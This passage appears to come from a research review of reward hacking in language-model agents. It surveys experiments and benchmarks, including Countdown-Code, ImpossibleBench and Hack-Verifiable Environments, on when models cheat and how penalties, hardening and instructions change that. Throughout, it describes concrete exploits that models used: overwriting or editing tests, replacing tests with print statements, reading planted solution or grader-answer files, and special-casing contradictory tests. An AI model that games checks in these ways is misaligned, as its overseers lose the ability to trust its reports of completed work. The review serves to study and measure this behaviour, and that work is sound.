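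Network size is the hardest of these to interpret. Pan and colleagues define optimisation power as the range of policies an agent can effectively search, so their measure includes capability. A larger traffic agent may stop the car because it is under more pressure, or because only a larger network can learn that strategy. Gao and colleagues found little sign that size matters by itself, although they compared only two sizes, which is too few to establish a trend. Their language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL divergence and had nearly the same gap between proxy and gold reward.

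A longer training run applies more optimisation pressure and also gives the agent more attempts. *SimHack* (2026) reports that in reinforcement learning on coding tasks, generating more answers to each prompt could make hacking start earlier, which it attributes to larger batches turning up rare hacks sooner. An experimenter who saw only the earlier start might think that the reward was exerting more pressure.

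KL divergence doesn't show whether a model has moved towards an exploit, as Wahi's examples illustrated. Gao and colleagues found that it is also a poor way to compare optimisation methods. Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the best of n answers, has a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, or only 5.9 when n is 1,000. Reinforcement learning needs a much larger divergence to produce a similar rise or fall in gold reward. The two methods look more alike when compared at the same proxy score.

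In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty worked much like stopping training early and didn't improve the gold reward at a given KL divergence. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. The penalty can also limit useful learning. In one setting of *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), where training had been suppressing hacking, a stronger KL penalty removed the suppression and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

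Best-of-n sampling lets researchers study selection without learning, but increasing n raises both the optimisation pressure and the chance of finding an exploit, so it cannot separate those two effects. If a model never produces the exploit, researchers cannot use best-of-n to measure how strongly the score rewards it, however large n is. As Wahi points out, a limit on updates, divergence or candidates controls only the quantity being limited. Stopping when the proxy score levels off is no safer, since the true reward may already have begun to fall.

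### The same score with a different starting model

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which the true reward is easy to compute. The model receives some numbers and must combine them to reach a target. It writes its answer in one file and can also edit a second file, which contains the test. The original instructions don't forbid changing the test. The proxy reward is one point if the test passes. The true reward requires the arithmetic to be correct for the original numbers and target. An answer counts as a hack if it earns the proxy reward but not the true reward.

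Only two of eight models learned to hack when trained with reinforcement learning alone. The others improved at the puzzle, though the same loophole was open to them throughout. A flawed reward and several hundred steps of optimisation were therefore not enough to make most of these models hack.

The researchers then took the models that had rarely hacked and trained them to imitate worked answers from o4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model (a stage called supervised fine-tuning), before repeating the reinforcement learning. They had kept only answers that passed the test, but about 1.2% of the 15,599 examples were hacks, because o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution. Two of the models went from almost no hacking to rates of 80–90% during reinforcement learning and more than 96% in the final evaluation, while Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero.

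Fine-tuning on thousands of examples changes more than a model's willingness to cheat, which confounds the comparison with unmodified models. To address this, Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacks from the examples for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and then ran the same reinforcement learning. Hacking stayed near zero and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest in any condition. The outcome depended on a small number of earlier examples, since the score, algorithm and amount of reinforcement learning were the same.

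They also ran a dose-response experiment on three smaller models, with 2,000 examples in every condition and hacks making up 5%, 10% or 20% of them. Higher proportions of hacks made hacking start earlier. For Llama 3.2 3B, all three conditions ended near an 80% hacking rate, so the proportion mainly affected the timing. For Qwen2.5-3B, the rate levelled off at about 19% with the lowest proportion and about 45–52% with the other two.

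The examples may have raised b, the starting inclination to violate in the log-odds formula. They may also have taught the model an exploit it would not otherwise have tried. After fine-tuning on examples, Qwen2.5-7B overwrote the test file in nearly every hack. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to hack without them, changed the target to a number it could reach. The examples seem to have affected how the model hacked as well as how often, but the experiment can't separate the effect of a higher b from the effect of learning the exploit.

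### Exploits and honest routes that training never finds

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports a more general failure to produce hacking through reinforcement learning. The AI research group built about 750 coding problems whose answer-checking programs contained 26 kinds of loophole. A model could, in principle, work out each loophole from hints in the problem descriptions. The group trained Qwen 3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and tried many variations of the training procedure. Unless told to look for hacks, the models learned to hack very slowly or not at all. In one run, the measure of hacking grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Many of the apparent hacks were faulty attempts to solve the problem properly that weak tests had let through.

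A separate experiment suggests that inability isn't the whole explanation. EleutherAI fine-tuned models on 13 of its 26 kinds of exploit and tested them on the rest. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35%. Without that request, GPT-OSS used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. This fits EleutherAI's suspicion that Qwen models don't readily generalise hacking from one problem to another, although Qwen 3 32B isn't one of the models it mainly used for reinforcement learning. With 26 loopholes spread over 750 problems, any particular exploit also had few chances to be reinforced during training.

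The same family does hack in other conditions. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) let models rewrite the tests for coding problems. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B hacked in 75.2% of test runs. In *Countdown-Code*, the same model learned no hacking from reinforcement learning alone. The experiments used different problems and training settings, so comparing them can't identify why the results differ, but it does show that the model's resistance to hacking isn't fixed.

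Flaws in a reward also differ in how long a model trains before it starts to exploit them. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), hacking began anywhere from step 68 to step 478, depending on the kind of bias in the score, so an experiment that stopped at step 200 would miss some of the flaws. The paper distinguishes how easily the model finds a bias during training from how far it can exploit that bias afterwards.

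*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) varied how hard it was to break the rules by using maths problems with hints that either offered a direct shortcut or took one, two or three further steps to use. Reward rose much later with the more complicated hints, but it eventually came close to the maximum in all four conditions. This looks more like slow discovery of the shortcut than a lasting effect of the extra effort. The log-odds formula predicts the same pattern if the reward doesn't penalise the extra steps.

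#### Discovery in the AI Safety Gridworlds

Training can also fail to find the honest route. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017, into text for language models. The model receives a map, its position and the possible actions, but no goal or safety rule. Training uses an observed reward, and in some environments a separate hidden reward measures what the designer wants.

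In one environment, a supervisor punishes the agent for taking a hazardous shortcut, but only when present. The observed reward includes this punishment, while the hidden reward reflects the designer's aim that the agent always avoid the shortcut. Before training, Qwen2.5 models of four sizes scored near the bottom on both. After training, observed reward exceeded hidden reward. The 14-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25, though the researchers stopped that run before it had fully converged. In a boat-racing environment, models stepped back and forth over one arrow instead of completing laps. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models both ended with an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near zero.

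Çağatan and Zhao attribute both failures to too little exploration. The models are competent enough to find a rewarding shortcut immediately, and training reinforces it before they try the safe route. The researchers asked the models to explore, gave them a longer history, rewarded individual steps more precisely and encouraged more random choices. None of these changes prevented the failures.

Their explanation fits the boat race better than the supervisor environment. In separate tests without further training, a larger model completed laps and earned about 24 points of observed reward. The loop therefore had little advantage in score, and the models may have settled on it because they found it first. In the supervisor environment, the shortcut scores higher whenever the supervisor is absent, even if a model has found the safe route, so fixing that failure would require changing the reward.

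Harmful behaviour appeared even where the observed reward matched the designer's aim. In an island environment, the agent loses a point for each step, and the episode ends if it enters the water. Smaller models learned to walk into the water because wandering without finding the goal lost more points. In one run, the 14-billion-parameter model found the goal and scored close to the maximum. An auditor who saw only the smaller models might wrongly conclude that the reward favoured entering the water.

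### Charging for violations

If the reward left out the rule, adding a penalty for breaking it should reduce violations. Osei (2026) tested this in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, using a simulated robot on a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. The robot can carry dirt to the bin or cover it with a rug. A sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty, so covering dirt raises the count as much as removing it. The true reward counts only deliveries to the bin. An agent trained on the sensor's readings covered two patches and delivered nothing.

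Osei then charged the agent two points for each patch it covered and for any dirt it was still carrying at the end. The final agent covered nothing and delivered two of the four patches. Before multiplication by two, the number of charged acts is the "cost", and it satisfies an exact identity:

total proxy gain = total true reward + total cost

The identity follows from what can happen to each patch. If the robot covers a patch, or picks it up but never delivers it, the proxy and the cost each rise by one. If the robot delivers it, the proxy and the true reward each rise by one. A patch that the robot leaves alone changes nothing. Summed over all patches, the true reward therefore equals the proxy gain minus the cost. A hard limit of K on the cost would guarantee a true reward of at least the proxy gain minus K, but the experiment didn't impose one. An agent that cleaned nothing would also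 satisfy this guarantee.

Throughout constrained reinforcement learning, "cost" means a penalty for violation. It corresponds to the expected sanction, s, in the filing model. The compliance cost in the cleaning world is the extra work of carrying dirt to the bin. Osei could have varied this work by moving the bin, but used one fixed layout for training.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because the penalised agent also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the true reward fell back towards that of the unpenalised agent, so the demonstrations were evidently important for finding or keeping the honest route. The reported results also contain an error. The paper gives the agents' total proxy gains as two and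 three, although both finish with a sensor reading of 23 on the same layout. This doesn't affect the identity, which follows from the rules of the environment.

*Countdown-Code* provides a cleaner test of penalties for hacking. Khalifa and colleagues started every run from the same fine-tuned model and deducted 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 points for a hack that would otherwise earn one point. Every penalty brought the hacking rate below 20%, and larger penalties reduced it further. The true reward continued to improve.

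Even so, a hack scored more than a failed honest attempt. With a deduction of 0.25, an honest attempt has the higher expected score only if the model has more than a 75% chance of solving the puzzle. With a deduction of 0.75, a chance above 25% is enough. The effect of a given penalty therefore depends on how likely an honest attempt is to succeed.

The researchers also left the score unchanged and told the model not to change the test. Hacking again fell below 20%, but this did not mean that the model solved more puzzles. The true reward fell to zero with a strict version of the instruction, and it settled near 40% with a milder one.

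*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) studies something closer to ordinary rule-breaking, because its agents are given the requirements for their tasks. Before training, the agent completed a task safely under restricted permissions in 72.9% of attempts. Training that rewarded only task completion reduced this to 25.0%, whereas training with a penalty for violations raised it to 91.7%. The agent was given the requirements in both cases, so the difference depended on whether the reward also reflected them. Safe completion requires both obedience and skill, so part of the improvement may come from greater skill. Lost skill is less likely to explain the fall, since that agent was practising the task.

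### When honest work earns too little

The timing of hacking may indicate its cause. In *Countdown-Code*, two models began to hack when their true reward levelled off, and two others when it dropped. The drop is weak evidence of a cause, because a hack has a true reward of zero by definition, so a model that hacks 96% of the time can't solve more than 4% of the puzzles honestly. The plateau is more suggestive, because those models may have started using the loophole when honest solutions stopped increasing their reward, although they may simply have happened to discover it then.

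Wu and Tang tested the role of honest reward more directly. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B, on medium and hard coding problems. A program earned half a point for compiling and three more for passing all the tests, which the model was allowed to rewrite. The same three-phase pattern appeared in five repeated runs of each model.

In many attempts during roughly the first ten steps, the models rewrote the tests but failed because their own programs couldn't pass the new ones. They then hacked less and tried to solve the problems honestly, with little success. After about step 25, they returned to hacking, more effectively, by replacing the tests with simple print statements. By the end of training, Phi hacked in 99.9% of test runs and Llama in 78.9%. Wu and Tang suggest that the honest phase indirectly taught the models what would count as a passing output, but they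 didn't test this.

Wu and Tang tested whether hacking returns when reward from honest solutions is scarce. On easy and medium problems, Phi kept solving them honestly and did not return to hacking. Llama, which solved fewer, did. In another experiment, they limited how many correct answers could influence each training update. Each step had 256 attempts, and the limit ranged from 50 correct answers down to 10. In both models, lower limits shortened the honest phase and made hacking return sooner.

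Limiting the number of correct answers is more informative than making the problems easier, because the problems stay the same. Easier problems change several things at once. They make an honest attempt more likely to succeed, which gives training more honest answers to reinforce. They should also make the first kind of hack more successful, since the model's program is more likely to pass the checks it wrote for itself. But the limit withholds reinforcement from honest success, so it changes the training signal and not the effort needed to solve a problem.

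Other work also suggests that honest reward matters. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) compared training sets of equal size and found that hacking began significantly later with easy problems than with hard ones. Doubling training on the easy set from 400 to 800 steps changed the hacking rate only slightly, so the easy problems seem to have done more than delay hacking. *SimHack* found that putting easy problems before hard ones led to earlier hacking than many other arrangements. This may be because the hard problems are then grouped at the end, where few correct answers compete with the hacks.

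A lower chance of success is one form of compliance cost, so the studies of difficulty come close to testing cost-sensitivity. However, no published training experiment appears to directly vary the time, steps or money needed to comply while keeping the problems, reward and amount of training the same. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) reports a "cost of compliance": agents under the strictest limit on violations lost about 16% of the return that an unconstrained agent earned. This loss resulted from the constraint, and the researchers didn't vary it to see whether violations changed. The log-odds formula predicts that harder training makes violations rise more steeply with any compliance cost that the score counts, but no training experiment has tested this.

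## Tests that make the honest route harder or easier

Researchers can also take a trained agent and change how hard it is to do the task honestly. The model's weights stay the same in every condition, so differences in training can't explain differences in the violation rate. These tests come closer than the training experiments to varying only compliance cost. But "harder" can mean several things, and the filing case helps to separate them.

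Suppose the source records load more slowly, so that the check takes ten minutes instead of two. The agent can still do the job honestly, but it takes more *effort*. Now suppose the check still takes two minutes, but the record system crashes half the time and a crash prevents the agent from filing the report. The effort is the same as it was originally, but the *chance of failure* is higher. If someone has deleted the source records, the task is *impossible* to complete honestly, however much time the agent spends. It can only skip the check or say that it can't do the job.

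Slowing the check and making an honest attempt less likely to succeed also enter the log-odds formula differently. Suppose a filed report earns one point, the check takes time worth k points, and an honest attempt succeeds with probability q. The honest route earns q − k on average and skipping the check earns 1, so the compliance cost is (1 − q) + k. Slowing the check can raise k without limit, but lowering q can add at most one point. An agent whose training score counted successes but ignored time should respond to q and not to k, unless it picked up an aversion to slow work elsewhere. A test that changes both at once can't show which one the agent responds to.

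### Puzzles with a planted shortcut

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, put language models in text games and planted ways to cheat. The agent plays with game tools and can also look through a simulated filesystem. One file holds the solution, and another shows the game's source code, which contains an exploitable bug. Software records a hack whenever the agent opens the solution file or uses the bug, so nobody has to judge a transcript. The standard prompts include the game's rules but no rule on whether the agent may read other files, so opening the solution file is closer to specification gaming than to breaking a stated rule.

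The researchers used five levels of difficulty in each of three games. In Wordle, where the player guesses a secret five-letter word, they cut the number of guesses allowed from six to two. In the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks between pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one, they raised the number of disks from three to seven. In the 15-puzzle, a grid of sliding tiles, they raised the number of random shuffling moves from 5 to 50. Five models each played every game ten times at each level, for a total of 750 plays. For most models and games, the hack rate rose steadily with difficulty.

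With only ten games per level, the standard error is about 16 percentage points for an agent that hacks half the time, so a difference between two neighbouring levels is weak evidence that difficulty matters. The upward trend is better evidence because it appears in most of the models and games.

Difficulty means different things in different games. A Wordle player with two guesses has less work than one with six, but is much more likely to lose. If agents hack more when they are allowed fewer guesses, extra effort can't be the reason.

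More disks require more effort. The shortest legal solution to the Tower of Hanoi takes 7 moves with three disks and 127 with seven. The planted bug lets the player put larger disks on smaller ones, which cuts the shortest solutions to 5 and 13 moves. Exploiting it therefore saves 2 moves in the easiest version and 114 in the hardest. However, a longer solution also gives the agent more chances to make a mistake, so the risk of failure probably rises.

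The solution file for this game lists the best sequence of legal moves. Reading it saves the agent from planning, but it must still make all 127 moves. If the number of moves matters most, then as disks are added, agents should start using the bug more often at a faster rate than they start reading the solution file. Roth and colleagues combined the two hacks into a single rate for this experiment, so their main result doesn't test this prediction.

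#### Making the shortcut harder

In another Wordle experiment, Roth and colleagues changed how hard it was to reach the solution file. They tested six levels of difficulty, with 30 runs per model at each. At the easiest level, the prompt told the agent where the file was. At the next, the agent had to list the contents of its home folder to find it. At higher levels, the file was deeper among decoy folders, and at the hardest it was also encrypted, with the key stored elsewhere. Hacking fell as the file became harder to reach.

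Lengthening the violating route reduces the effort saved by breaking the rule, so cost-sensitivity predicts the fall in hacking. But two models, Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5, hacked in every run at the easiest level and in none at any other. One extra command to list a folder seems too little effort to explain a drop from 100% to zero. These models may never have looked for the file, or they may have taken the prompt's mention of it as permission to read it.

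The researchers also let three models play ten Wordle games in a row with memory of the earlier games, and repeated this 20 times per model. The agents often played several games before their first hack, and after that they almost always hacked again. Roth and colleagues call hacking "addictive". A simpler explanation is that once an agent has found the solution file, it no longer has to search for it, so cheating takes less work.

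The hack rate would also be higher after an earlier hack if some series involved more hacking than others. Suppose the agent hacks in 90% of games in half of the series and never hacks in the rest. The overall hack rate is 45%, but the rate after an earlier hack is 90%, even if no game affects the next. Experimenters measuring how the difficulty of following the rules affects hacking should therefore start each run with an empty memory.

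### Longer tasks with honest solutions

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on four kinds of work: cleaning data, searching logs, speeding up programs and rebuilding a dataset from fragments. Each kind has six steps and can be done honestly, but the tasks also contain shortcuts that real evaluations often leave open. In one task, the agent must find certain identifiers in a 50-megabyte log, and searching the log takes about eight tool calls. In one run, OpenAI's o3 found a file of precomputed answers meant for the grader and copied the identifiers from it in two calls.

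Every step has a standard and a hard variant. Successful honest runs took a median of 12 tool calls on standard variants and 23 on hard ones. The exploit rate (the share of runs with at least one logged exploit) was higher on the hard variants for all 13 models. Thaman concludes that models turn to exploits when honest work becomes complex enough relative to the shortcuts, and describes this as optimisation pressure favouring exploits. But each model had the same weights on both variants, so the amount of training can't explain the rise by itself.

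A longer task also gives the agent more opportunities to cheat. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of using an exploit at every tool call, regardless of how much work remains. It isn't sensitive to cost at all, yet its exploit rate will be higher over 23 calls than over 12. If p is the rate on standard tasks, the rate on hard tasks should be

1 − (1 − p)^(23/12)

Applying this to five of the models gives the last column below.

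| Model | Standard | Hard | Hard rate expected from extra calls alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% | 21.4% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% | 12.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% | 7.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% |

For o3, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the extra calls alone would produce about the increase that Thaman found. For GPT-4o, they would produce less than half of its exploit rate on hard tasks, so something else may have changed its behaviour. The calculation is rough because the medians of 12 and 23 are for honest runs, and an agent that cheats may stop much sooner. Even so, it shows that a higher exploit rate on longer tasks isn't enough to establish cost-sensitivity.

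Besides changing the number of steps, the hard variants contain two to ten times as much data, more decoys, more adversarial inputs and more hidden checks, and they set tighter limits on time and memory. Tighter limits raise the chance of failure, much as fewer guesses do in Wordle. Thaman says that the available exploits stay the same. But the benchmark's policy on file access groups decoys with cached answers, as information that could help an agent game the evaluation. If decoys can help in this way, adding them may create more opportunities to cheat as well as more work.

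The low exploit rates also deserve some caution, because some are hard to reconcile with the reported sample. Thaman reports ten instances of each kind of work per model. With six steps per instance, that gives 60 observations, so a single exploit would produce a rate of 1.7%, but some rates for one model on one kind of work are as low as 0.3%. Thaman acknowledges that the increases for models starting near zero aren't individually statistically significant, and relies on the pattern across all 13 models.

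#### When more data makes honesty easier

*BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, such as test examples that nearly duplicate the training examples. Judges classified 57.1% of the submitted solutions as reward hacking, and the rate fell as the datasets grew. The paper suggests that larger datasets make it easier for a model to learn the real pattern without the shortcuts.

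In Thaman's tasks, larger inputs were one of several changes that together increased the honest work. In *BAITBENCH*, larger inputs probably made the honest work more likely to succeed. Extra data usually takes longer to process, but if the suggested explanation for *BAITBENCH* is right, the better chance of success outweighed any extra effort. An experimenter who used dataset size as a measure of difficulty would therefore draw opposite conclusions from the two benchmarks about the effect of difficulty.

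Results based on observed difficulty are even harder to interpret. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) put a folder containing the solution and tests into each of 89 realistic programming tasks. Agents opened these files more often on harder tasks. But the study classified difficulty by how long the models took to solve each task, and didn't make any task harder while keeping the rest of it the same. Tasks that take longer may also have vaguer instructions or require more exploration of the filesystem, which would make an agent more likely to come across the folder.

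An agent that cheats by copying the solution may also finish sooner, making a difficult task look easy. Measuring difficulty from honest runs in a version without the folder would avoid this.

Half of the first hacks in these tasks occurred in the first quarter of the run, so in those cases the agent can't have turned to the files only after a long series of failed honest attempts. It may have expected the honest work to be difficult, or read whatever it found while looking around.

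#### Longer chains and hidden checks

Thaman also joined steps into chains in which each step needs the previous step's output. A grader recomputes the earlier outputs, so an agent that invents them risks rejection. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two steps. Their rate rose moderately up to four steps, jumped at five, and then levelled off or fell slightly.

The amount of work alone doesn't obviously explain the jump at five steps. Thaman points out that in the first four steps, the agent can check its own output, for instance by comparing the number of records. The fifth is the first step that the grader tests against data or limits the agent can't inspect. So when the chain grows to five steps, the agent may also become less certain that honest work will pass.

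The jump is also based on few chains. Each of the 13 models was tested on five chains of each length, so there are 65 chains of length five, and the average exploit rate of 8.1% at that length corresponds to about five of them. Testing some chains with the hidden check at the second step and others with no hidden check would show whether length or uncertainty about the check matters more.

#### Hardening the environment

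Thaman then left the work itself alone and made the shortcuts harder to use, which the benchmark calls *hardening*. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks that agents completed correctly barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Hardening had four parts, which Thaman also tested separately:

| Measure added | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Random file names or codes that must carry through the work | 5.2% |
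| Checks that the agent performed each step | 4.4% |
| No access to files outside those the task needs | 4.1% |
| Strict grading outside the agent's reach | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

If the four measures each removed their share of the exploits independently, together they would leave a rate of about 1.3%. The measured rate is a little lower, at 0.8%, so the measures don't seem to overlap much.

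The result shows that violations can fall sharply without any sign that honest work has become easier. This is evidence that the difficulty of complying doesn't fully explain rule-breaking. But hardening changes both the opportunity to cheat and the specification. Removing the answer file prevents even an agent inclined to cheat from reading it. Stricter grading corrects the score by denying credit to fabricated reports.

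Hardening also doesn't work quite like a sanction, because the system prompt doesn't mention monitoring or penalties. An agent can discover the new checks only by inspecting its surroundings or failing one. To isolate the effect of the specification, an experimenter would keep every file in place, change only whether a violation earns credit, and tell the agent about the change.

### Tasks that no honest agent can complete

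A small student project tested four models on a task that went from feasible to impossible. The models had to write a Python function that sorts lists of up to 10,000 numbers within a time limit, and they could edit their own code and the tests. The students tightened the limit over four levels. Python's built-in sorting function was fast enough for the first two, but the last two were impossible to meet without cheating.

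The students crossed these levels with three versions of a threat and two versions of the instructions, one of which prohibited changing the tests, but they ran each of the 24 combinations only once per model. The agents never hacked in the 48 runs where the task was feasible, but did so in 34 of the 48 where it was impossible. GPT-5 mini hacked in all 12 of its impossible runs and Llama 4 Maverick in 2.

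The large jump shows that agents can resort to hacking when the honest route is impossible, but it doesn't show how they respond when that route is only long. At both feasible levels, the honest solution was a call to a standard function, so a tighter limit required no extra work. An agent that would readily cheat to avoid an hour of programming might still not have cheated at either level.

The prompt's wording also had a large effect. The original prompt encouraged the agents to be creative and consider every option. When the students toned it down, Claude Opus 4 went from 10 hacks in 24 runs to one in 36, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro again hacked 10 times. This suggests that some models cheat when a task is impossible, and that the prompt helps determine which ones do.

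#### Contradictory tests

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) studied impossible tasks on a larger scale, using existing programming problems with tests altered to contradict the written description. For example, the description might require a function to return 4 for a certain input while the test requires 5. The instructions tell the agent to follow the description and leave the tests alone. An agent that passes must have cheated, whether by editing the tests or by writing code that recognises the altered case.

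Cheating depended heavily on the type of problem. With one altered value, GPT-5 cheated in 76% of tasks based on SWE-bench, which asks agents to repair real software projects, but in only 2.9% of tasks based on LiveCodeBench, a collection of shorter programming problems. Both sets are equally impossible, so impossibility alone can't explain the difference. It may be partly due to the agents having a full set of tools for the software projects and only a minimal set-up for the shorter problems.

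The difficulty of the exploit also seems to matter. In another version of the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers kept the correct test and added a second one that contradicted it. Code that handles one special case is no longer enough, because the same input must produce two different outputs. GPT-5 could still cheat by editing the tests or by counting how often they called the function, and its cheating rate was 54%.

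Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues used a similar task, in which they changed one test in each programming problem to expect a wrong answer. An agent counted as gaming the specification only if it passed every test, including the wrong one. Across the frontier models, the version with easy problems had one of the highest average exploit rates of their eight settings. This result does not necessarily contradict the idea that harder tasks produce more cheating. On a hard problem, an agent willing to cheat on the altered test may still fail the others, so the exploit is also harder to complete.

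Repeated failure may encourage cheating. When Zhong and colleagues allowed several submissions, with feedback on failed tests, average cheating on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks rose from 33% to 38%. Honest performance on the original tasks also rose, from 80% to 83%. More submissions give an agent more chances to find a working exploit, so the rise in cheating may not reflect a greater willingness to cheat. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) found that a signal inside models of the task going badly rose before hacks, which is some evidence that failure itself has an effect.

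Later models cheat on impossible tasks at least as readily as earlier ones. Roth and colleagues ran *ImpossibleBench* on four models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and all four cheated on between 78% and 100% of the tasks. GLM-5.2 cheated least often of the four on these tasks, but most often on the researchers' own programming tasks, which have honest solutions. How often a model cheats on impossible tasks is therefore a poor guide to how often it cheats when an honest solution exists but takes more work.

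### Permission to stop

An agent given an impossible task may have no good way to say so. In the main version of *ImpossibleBench*, the agent had to continue for a fixed number of turns and received an error message after each failed submission. Zhong and colleagues also tested a version in which the agent could end the run at once by submitting a phrase that asked for human intervention. With this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's fell from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

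This is one of the largest effects of making honesty easier without changing the model, and it fits the cost-sensitivity explanation because the agent no longer has to spend its remaining turns failing. However, the agent also learns from the new option that the task may contain an error, which it might not otherwise have considered. Ending the run also mechanically prevents later cheating. It would be useful to compare these agents with ones that get the same warning about faulty tasks but can't stop early.

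Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested a similar "fallback" in three settings. In two, the agent could abandon a programming problem with a faulty test. In the third, it had to complete several data-entry tasks, one of which had an empty instruction file, and the fallback let it skip that task and do the others. Exploit rates fell sharply for models from OpenAI and xAI, but stayed about the same or rose slightly for the other models.

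The fallback worked best for data entry, where it brought the exploit rate below 3% for every model except Grok 4, whose rate fell to 7%. It had less effect on the programming problems. This may be because the data-entry agent gives up only one answer and can still complete the rest of its work, while the programming agent gives up the whole problem. That would be a form of cost-sensitivity, but the settings also differ in the kind of exploit and the skill it requires. A better test would vary how much work the agent must abandon while keeping the setting the same.

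### Instructions not to cheat

An instruction can change the violation rate without any change to the task or the scoring program. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues added a "no exploit" instruction to each of their eight settings, naming the exploit to avoid. Average exploit rates fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. The effect was greatest in a sales task where the agent couldn't reach its quota with valid sales. When told not to log invalid sales, the models almost always missed the quota rather than log them. The instructions had less effect in the programming settings.

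The result in the sales task makes it unlikely that the prospect of failure compelled the models to cheat, because failure was just as certain with the instruction as without it. The models may have treated the quota as the most important part of their task until the instruction changed that.

The wording of the prompt mattered even more in *ImpossibleBench*. Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts on LiveCodeBench tasks whose tests contradicted the task description. All four prohibited changes to the tests. The loosest told the agent to follow the description and pass all the tests, which was impossible. The strictest told it to stop and explain if the tests were flawed, and not to shape its code to pass them. GPT-5's cheating rate was 92% under the loosest prompt and 1% under the strictest, while o3's fell from above 85% to 33%.

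The strictest prompt combines a clearer rule with permission to stop, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The 92% is also harder to interpret because an agent told to pass every test is obeying part of its prompt when it special-cases one. Some of the fall may come from removing the conflict in the prompt, which is closer to correcting the specification than to making honesty easier.

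Roth and colleagues varied the instructions in smaller steps in their 89 programming tasks. A note in the planted folder described the solution and test files, but the original task prompt didn't prohibit reading them. With that prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5% of runs. A vague warning about unintended solutions reduced this to 15.9%, and one about an information leak reduced it to 5.7%. When the prompt prohibited opening solution or test files, or named the folder, the rate was zero.

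Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate instead rose from 47.7% to 59.8% with the vague warning, and it still opened the files in 16.3% of runs when told not to read the folder. A warning that a shortcut exists may lead some agents to look for it. Effects were also uneven in other benchmarks. In the text games, Roth and colleagues found that instructions to play fairly reduced hacking in all five models without eliminating it. In *BAITBENCH*, DeepSeek V4 Pro hacked 8.3 percentage points more often when the prompt included a rule about valid methods.

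These effects matter for experiments that vary how hard it is to comply, because a harder task often comes with a longer or differently worded prompt. They also limit what the comparison of easy and hard programming tasks can show. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni analysed difficulty only in runs with the vague warning, where the agent had to work out whether the folder was off limits. Harder work may have made the agents more willing to read the warning loosely without making them more willing to break a rule that named the folder.

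## Tests that state prices, fines and threats

An experimenter can also leave the work as it is and write an incentive into the prompt. In the filing case, the prompt might say that an auditor will deduct points for missing checks, or that the company will replace an agent that files too few reports. The deduction discourages violations by raising the expected sanction, while the threat of replacement encourages them, because penalising failure makes it riskier to attempt the job honestly.

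Stated incentives are easy to vary, but the agent is never fined or replaced. The tests measure how it responds to a description of a penalty, and the description may also suggest how seriously the company takes the rule.

### Buying toner under a regulation

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol tested twelve language models as purchasing assistants. An employee asks which of five suppliers to buy printer toner from. Two suppliers hold an ISO 14001 environmental certificate and charge $5,200 and $5,800. The other three have no certificate and charge between $2,800 and $3,100. The prompt tells the agent to be cost-conscious and mentions a state environmental regulation on purchases over $1,000. A run counts as compliant if the agent recommends a certified supplier.

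The researchers combined three wordings of the rule with four penalty conditions, making twelve prompts. In the imperative wording, the regulation "now requires" certified suppliers. The informational wording mentions only that the state has enacted a regulation covering such purchases, and the discretionary wording adds that it isn't mandatory. The penalty conditions are no mention of a penalty, a $2,400 fine with an audit "unlikely but possible", a $4,800 fine with an audit "possible", and a $7,200 fine with an audit "likely". Each model was given each prompt 25 times.

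Overall compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% across models. Some of this range comes from the discretionary wording, which allows agents to pick an uncertified supplier. With the imperative wording alone, the models' average compliance ranged from about 77% to 100%. When the prompt mentioned no regulation, the models chose a certified supplier in at most 8% of runs.

Averaging the published rates across the twelve models gives this pattern:

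| Wording | No fine | Small fine | Medium fine | Large fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperative | 98% | 84% | 95% | 99% |
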